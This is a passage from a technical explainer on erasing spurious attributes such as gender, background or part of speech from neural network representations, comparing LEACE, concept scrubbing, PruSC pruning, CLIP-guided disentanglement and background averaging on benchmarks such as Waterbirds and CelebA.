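These nonlinear traces matter less if the erasure comes just before the final linear layer, since that layer can't decode them. But refitting that layer can bring back biased predictions. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured the gap in profession-prediction accuracy between women and men. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about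 two thirds of the improvement.

If the erasure comes earlier in the network, later nonlinear layers can turn the remaining traces of the attribute back into a linear feature. *LEACE* therefore also describes *concept scrubbing*, which erases the attribute at every layer. This method fits each layer's eraser to activations computed with the previous erasers in place, because those erasers can change what later layers receive.

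Scrubbing part of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B increased its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions made no difference. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between features increased the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from predicting with only the frequencies of words and word pieces. The choice of erasure method can therefore greatly change how important a property appears.

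The attribute can also return during further training. If the background still predicts the class in the new training data, using it still lowers the loss, and the earlier layers can encode it in a direction that the eraser doesn't remove. Projecting out the attribute's direction at every fine-tuning step prevents the network from using that direction, but not from encoding the attribute in another. Refitting the eraser as the features change would block new linear directions too, though *LEACE* leaves open whether training would then encode the attribute in a purely nonlinear form.

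### Changing the network instead

Other methods change how the network computes its features. Le and colleagues, whose clusters separated men from women in a hair-color network, use such clusters in a method called PruSC:

1. Run k-means on the trained network's representations.
2. Select about a tenth of the training images, with equal numbers from each class and extra weight on images that fall in clusters dominated by another class.
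3. Freeze the weights and learn which of them to delete. The loss pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images from the same cluster.
4. Delete about half the weights and briefly fine-tune the rest on the selected images.

PruSC needs no group labels, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA and from 34.4% to 75.1% on skin lesions. With a smaller network on CelebA, the full method reached 89.6%. Fine-tuning on the selected images without deleting any weights reached 78.9%. Much of the improvement therefore came from better-balanced data. Deleting weights without the loss that breaks up clusters gave 41.8% even after fine-tuning, and omitting the fine-tuning gave 43.7%.

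Both classes are kinds of bird, so Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, give CLIP the word "bird" and record which parts of each image CLIP responds to. They then train a network with two sets of features, one guided towards those parts and the other towards the rest of the image, and classify with the first set alone. CLIP can make mistakes, but the word "bird" applies equally to both classes, so the word can't directly favour one of them.

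*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) starts from an approximately linear structure in models trained on images and text, where the representation of an object in a scene is close to the sum of the representations of the object alone and the scene alone. The cosine similarity between that representation and the sum averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with about 0.75 or less for networks trained only on images.

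If each background adds a vector to the object's representation, averaging over many backgrounds should leave the object's representation plus a constant. Zaazou and Thomas paste each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting representations to get a target. They then train the network to map the object to its target on any background. Finally, they train a linear classifier on ordinary training data.

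The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before and after each method. The starting networks differ, so the improvements are only roughly comparable.

| Method | 95% agreement | 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PruSC | 74.9% → 82.5% | not tested by Le and colleagues |
| Guided by the word "bird" | 64.9% → 84.4% | 46.4% → 79.7% |
| Background averaging, with CLIP | 61.6% → 92.1% | 24.5% → 91.8% |

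PruSC may not work as well on other networks. When Zaazou and Thomas applied it to CLIP, it scored 56.4% at 95% agreement, less than a plain linear classifier.

In their own result at 100% agreement, the classifier's training data contained no minority images, but the earlier stage supplied the missing combinations by pasting birds onto random backgrounds, using the same collections of birds and scenes from which Waterbirds was made. Exposure to these images doesn't fully explain the result, since ordinary training on the same composites gave only 71.4%. The method also improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on real photographs of birds. It can't help when the attribute is part of the object, such as gender in CelebA.

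### When erasure beats reweighting the head

If balanced data is available and only one classifier matters, erasure adds little, because refitting the last layer can already reduce the background's weight to zero.

Reweighting fails when there are no minority images. At 100% agreement, Liu and colleagues found that refitting the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 48.2%, barely above the 46.4% from standard training. LEACE fitted to the same images would do no better. Because b and a are always equal in those images, LEACE turns (b, a) into (b − a, 0), which is zero for every training image. But someone could estimate the background's direction from other images, such as empty scenes, and erase it without any images of waterbirds on land.

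Erasure can also be useful when many people will train their own classifiers on the same features. They may not have attribute labels, and if the features are corrected once, they don't each have to balance their data. Zaazou and Thomas trained a network to ignore backgrounds using vehicles other than trucks and motorbikes. In a later test, the training images always showed cars on grass and trucks on water, and the network's worst-group accuracy was still 30 points higher than the original network's.

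When the aim is privacy, reweighting the classifier does not protect the attribute, because anyone who receives the features can train a new classifier. Linear erasure gives only partial protection. After erasure with LEACE, a recipient who knew the diagnosis could still detect chest tubes with an AUROC of 0.771.
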